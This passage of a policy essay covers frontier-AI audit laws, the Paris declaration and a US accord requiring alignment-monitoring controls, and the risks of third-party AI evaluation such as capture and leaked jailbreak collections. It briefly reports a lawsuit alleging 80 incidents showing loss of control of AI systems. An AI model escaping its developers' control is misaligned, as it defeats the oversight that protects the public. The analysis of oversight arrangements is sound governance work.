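Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Federal legislation could displace all three states' laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would require audits twice a year and fine companies up to $1 million a day. They later split up the bill and introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the act would require developers of the most advanced models to publish information about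 them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations.

By mid-September the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing, which Obernolte hoped would happen in November. The related proposal to override state laws on how companies build models would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Replacing three state laws with one federal law that requires audits could leave the public better informed, but only if Congress passes the audit requirement along with the override.

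### Promises in Paris and Washington

The signatories of the Paris call of November 2026 promised to publish evaluation findings as well as give early warnings. The official text, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits them to publish "the non-sensitive findings" in a standard format. They also agree to create a public repository, which might contain red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and the results of risk assessments and stress tests.

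A common format would make it easier for customers to compare companies' scores. The repository is less clearly useful. A published protocol shows readers how testers worked and does little harm, but developers could train on a benchmark's questions if they were published. The signatories can decide for themselves what counts as sensitive, and the text sets no deadline for any of this.

The official list of signatories has nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Early press reports counted six governments and ten companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and that it sets no shared limits on risk. The signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for incidents, and they see value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements.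 They agree that it is worth exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help, but they haven't agreed to create one.

Washington has set firmer dates. In September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House's statement on what they agreed:

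- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models.
- By the same date, the companies will announce a process for implementing controls that monitor their models' alignment.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for these controls.
- Also by 31 January, they will "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance with the accord.

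The auditors should be in place a month before the standards they might use, which is an odd order. None of these milestones requires anyone to publish what the auditors find. An auditor who reports only to the board could still make a company safer, because directors may act on bad news they wouldn't have heard from managers. But customers would learn only that an audit had taken place, which is nearly useless if they don't know how often the auditor finds fault.

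### Capture, goodwill and leaks

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and one that also wants paid work has a stronger reason. This danger is called capture. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to thezvi, though Goodfire turned it down. Capture can happen without dishonesty. If a company picks the least worried of five qualified evaluators, the public will get an overly optimistic report even if all five are sincere.

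A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories that had to hire firms to measure their pollution. The firms systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers then had auditors assigned to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI developers could pay into a similar fund and have someone else assign the evaluators. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations can evaluate models, and rechecking an evaluation costs more than rechecking a pollution reading.

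Evaluators also depend on the developer's goodwill. A company that dislikes a report can offer less access next time, and it can keep awkward subjects out of the agreed scope. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more open during the talks. The right to describe the limits of their access partly protects evaluators, because the public can at least see when a company keeps refusing it. A law that guarantees access would protect them more. The state can also sue, as California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the attorney general claims that the breach of Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can uncover documents that a company would never volunteer, but usually long after the event.

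Even a willing company may overwhelm a small team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," one security professional says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. That is a good reason not to treat their report as a certificate of safety, but auditors can find a common problem without reading everything. If the team checks a random tenth of the company's internal incidents, and the company has wrongly classed 20 incidents as harmless, the team has an 88% chance of finding at least one of them. If there is only one such incident, the chance is 10%. These figures assume that the evaluators choose the sample, which they can't do if the company decides which records they may see.

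Companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and computers, as METR and Redwood Research did. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. But a researcher who can't work for another lab for months afterwards may decline the job.

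Leaks of attack material would hurt more people, and the risk depends on where the intermediary keeps the material. Suppose six labs each have a 2% chance a year of having their collection of jailbreaks stolen. On average, 0.12 collections leak a year, and all six almost never leak together. If an institute stores a copy of every collection and has a 1% chance a year of being robbed, the average rises to 0.18. More importantly, there is now a 1% chance each year that a thief gets every collection at once. The institute could avoid most of this added risk by running its tests at each lab and taking away only the results, but it would then be slower to notice that the same jailbreak worked on several labs' models.

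Relying on a single intermediary also means relying on its judgement. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, ran the study of four developers, tested OpenAI's monitoring and now works inside both companies. If its methods have a blind spot, similar flaws could go unnoticed throughout the industry. A second evaluator helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. If each independently overlooks 30% of serious flaws, both will overlook only 9%, but if they rely on the same records and tests, the figure could stay close to 30%. This is a reason to give several teams access and let each choose its own methods. The teams can publish their methods even when they can't publish the evidence, so that outsiders can point out what the evaluators forgot to check.
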